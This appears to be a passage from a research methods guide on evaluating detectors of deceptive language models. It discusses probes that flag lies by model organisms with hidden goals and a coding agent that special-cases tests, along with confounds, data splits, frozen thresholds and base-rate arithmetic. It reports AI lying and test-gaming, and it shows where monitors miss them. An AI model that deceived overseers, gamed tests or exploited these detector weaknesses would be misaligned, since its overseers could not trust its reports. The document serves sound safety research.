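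The rise to 93% is weaker evidence than it seems, because every lie in that version follows an answer in which the organism shows its hidden behaviour, while the honest denials follow questions about other topics. The probe could be detecting the deliberately wrong maths answer instead of the lie about it. The wrong answer also puts evidence of the behaviour into the text, which makes the case much more like the probe's training data. Adding honest denials that follow equally wrong maths answers would separate these explanations.

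Other detectors found a signal that the probe missed. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.80, and the model's own probabilities had one of 0.72. Both should have been closer to 0.5 if the model had no awareness of the goal, unless they were detecting the topic. In a separate comparison, Cooney and colleagues' simpler "did you lie?" probe also did slightly better on this behaviour (about 0.74 against 0.70), although the two studies used different questions.

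The explanation would also weaken the other results. The team counted a denial as a lie only if the organism's reasoning revealed the hidden goal, and the maths denials passed that check. If the model did not believe what it wrote in its reasoning, the check is unreliable and the labels for the other organisms are less certain too. If it did, the probe missed 95% of the lies. A researcher can avoid this dilemma by deciding before the test what would show that an organism lacks the belief, and applying the same rule to the organisms on which the detector succeeds.

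### Splits, thresholds and base rates

All episodes from one scenario should be on the same side of the split. For the coding agent, a scenario is a programming task. If some attempts at a task help to choose the feature and others test it, a feature that tracks the task can look like one that tracks special-casing. The held-out episodes must not influence any choice, including the choice of layer, pooling rule and threshold.

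Confidence intervals should also treat the scenario as the unit. In each of 2,000 rounds, Jiang and colleagues drew test problems at random with replacement, kept all the runs from each one, and recalculated the AUROC. Their interval is the middle 95% of the results. Another *Telling FIBS* experiment used politically sensitive questions. Each model gave at least 100 honest answers, but for some models these came from as few as two questions. The team resampled individual answers in that experiment and warns that the intervals are too narrow.

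The researcher should freeze the threshold before the final test and set it using scores calculated the same way as the test scores. Cooney and colleagues found a mismatch in the released code for the deception probe trained on facts. The probe averages its scores over a response, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this reduced recall on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

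A frozen threshold can produce a different false-alarm rate on new data. The FAR.AI team set a threshold to flag 5% of honest training-style examples, then applied it to the exam questions with hints. On most of the larger models, the main probe flagged 0% to 7% of the honest answers. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the probes that read several layers and tokens flagged between 20% and 97%. The researcher should report the false-alarm rate on the new episodes without changing the threshold, because adjusting it would make those episodes development data.

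If a feature raises no false alarms in 300 independent honest episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 1%. With a true rate of p, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. Resampling the episodes does not reveal this uncertainty, because every resample also contains zero false alarms.

The bound is looser if several episodes come from the same task. Suppose the 300 episodes come from 15 tasks, with 20 episodes per task, and outcomes within a task have a correlation of 0.2. A standard approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. The 300 episodes then carry about as much information as 62 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to nearly 5%.

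When misconduct is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. One example is a detector with 94% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, like the probe on the Bird Labs organism. If one episode in 1,000 is bad, then in 100,000 episodes it would catch 94 of the 100 bad ones and flag 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 4.5% of its alarms (94 of 2,092) would be right. In a test set where 20% of the episodes are bad, roughly the share in HACKTRACE, 92% of the same detector's alarms would be right.

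If one episode in 1,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Showing a rate that low would take about 3,200 independent honest episodes with no false alarms.
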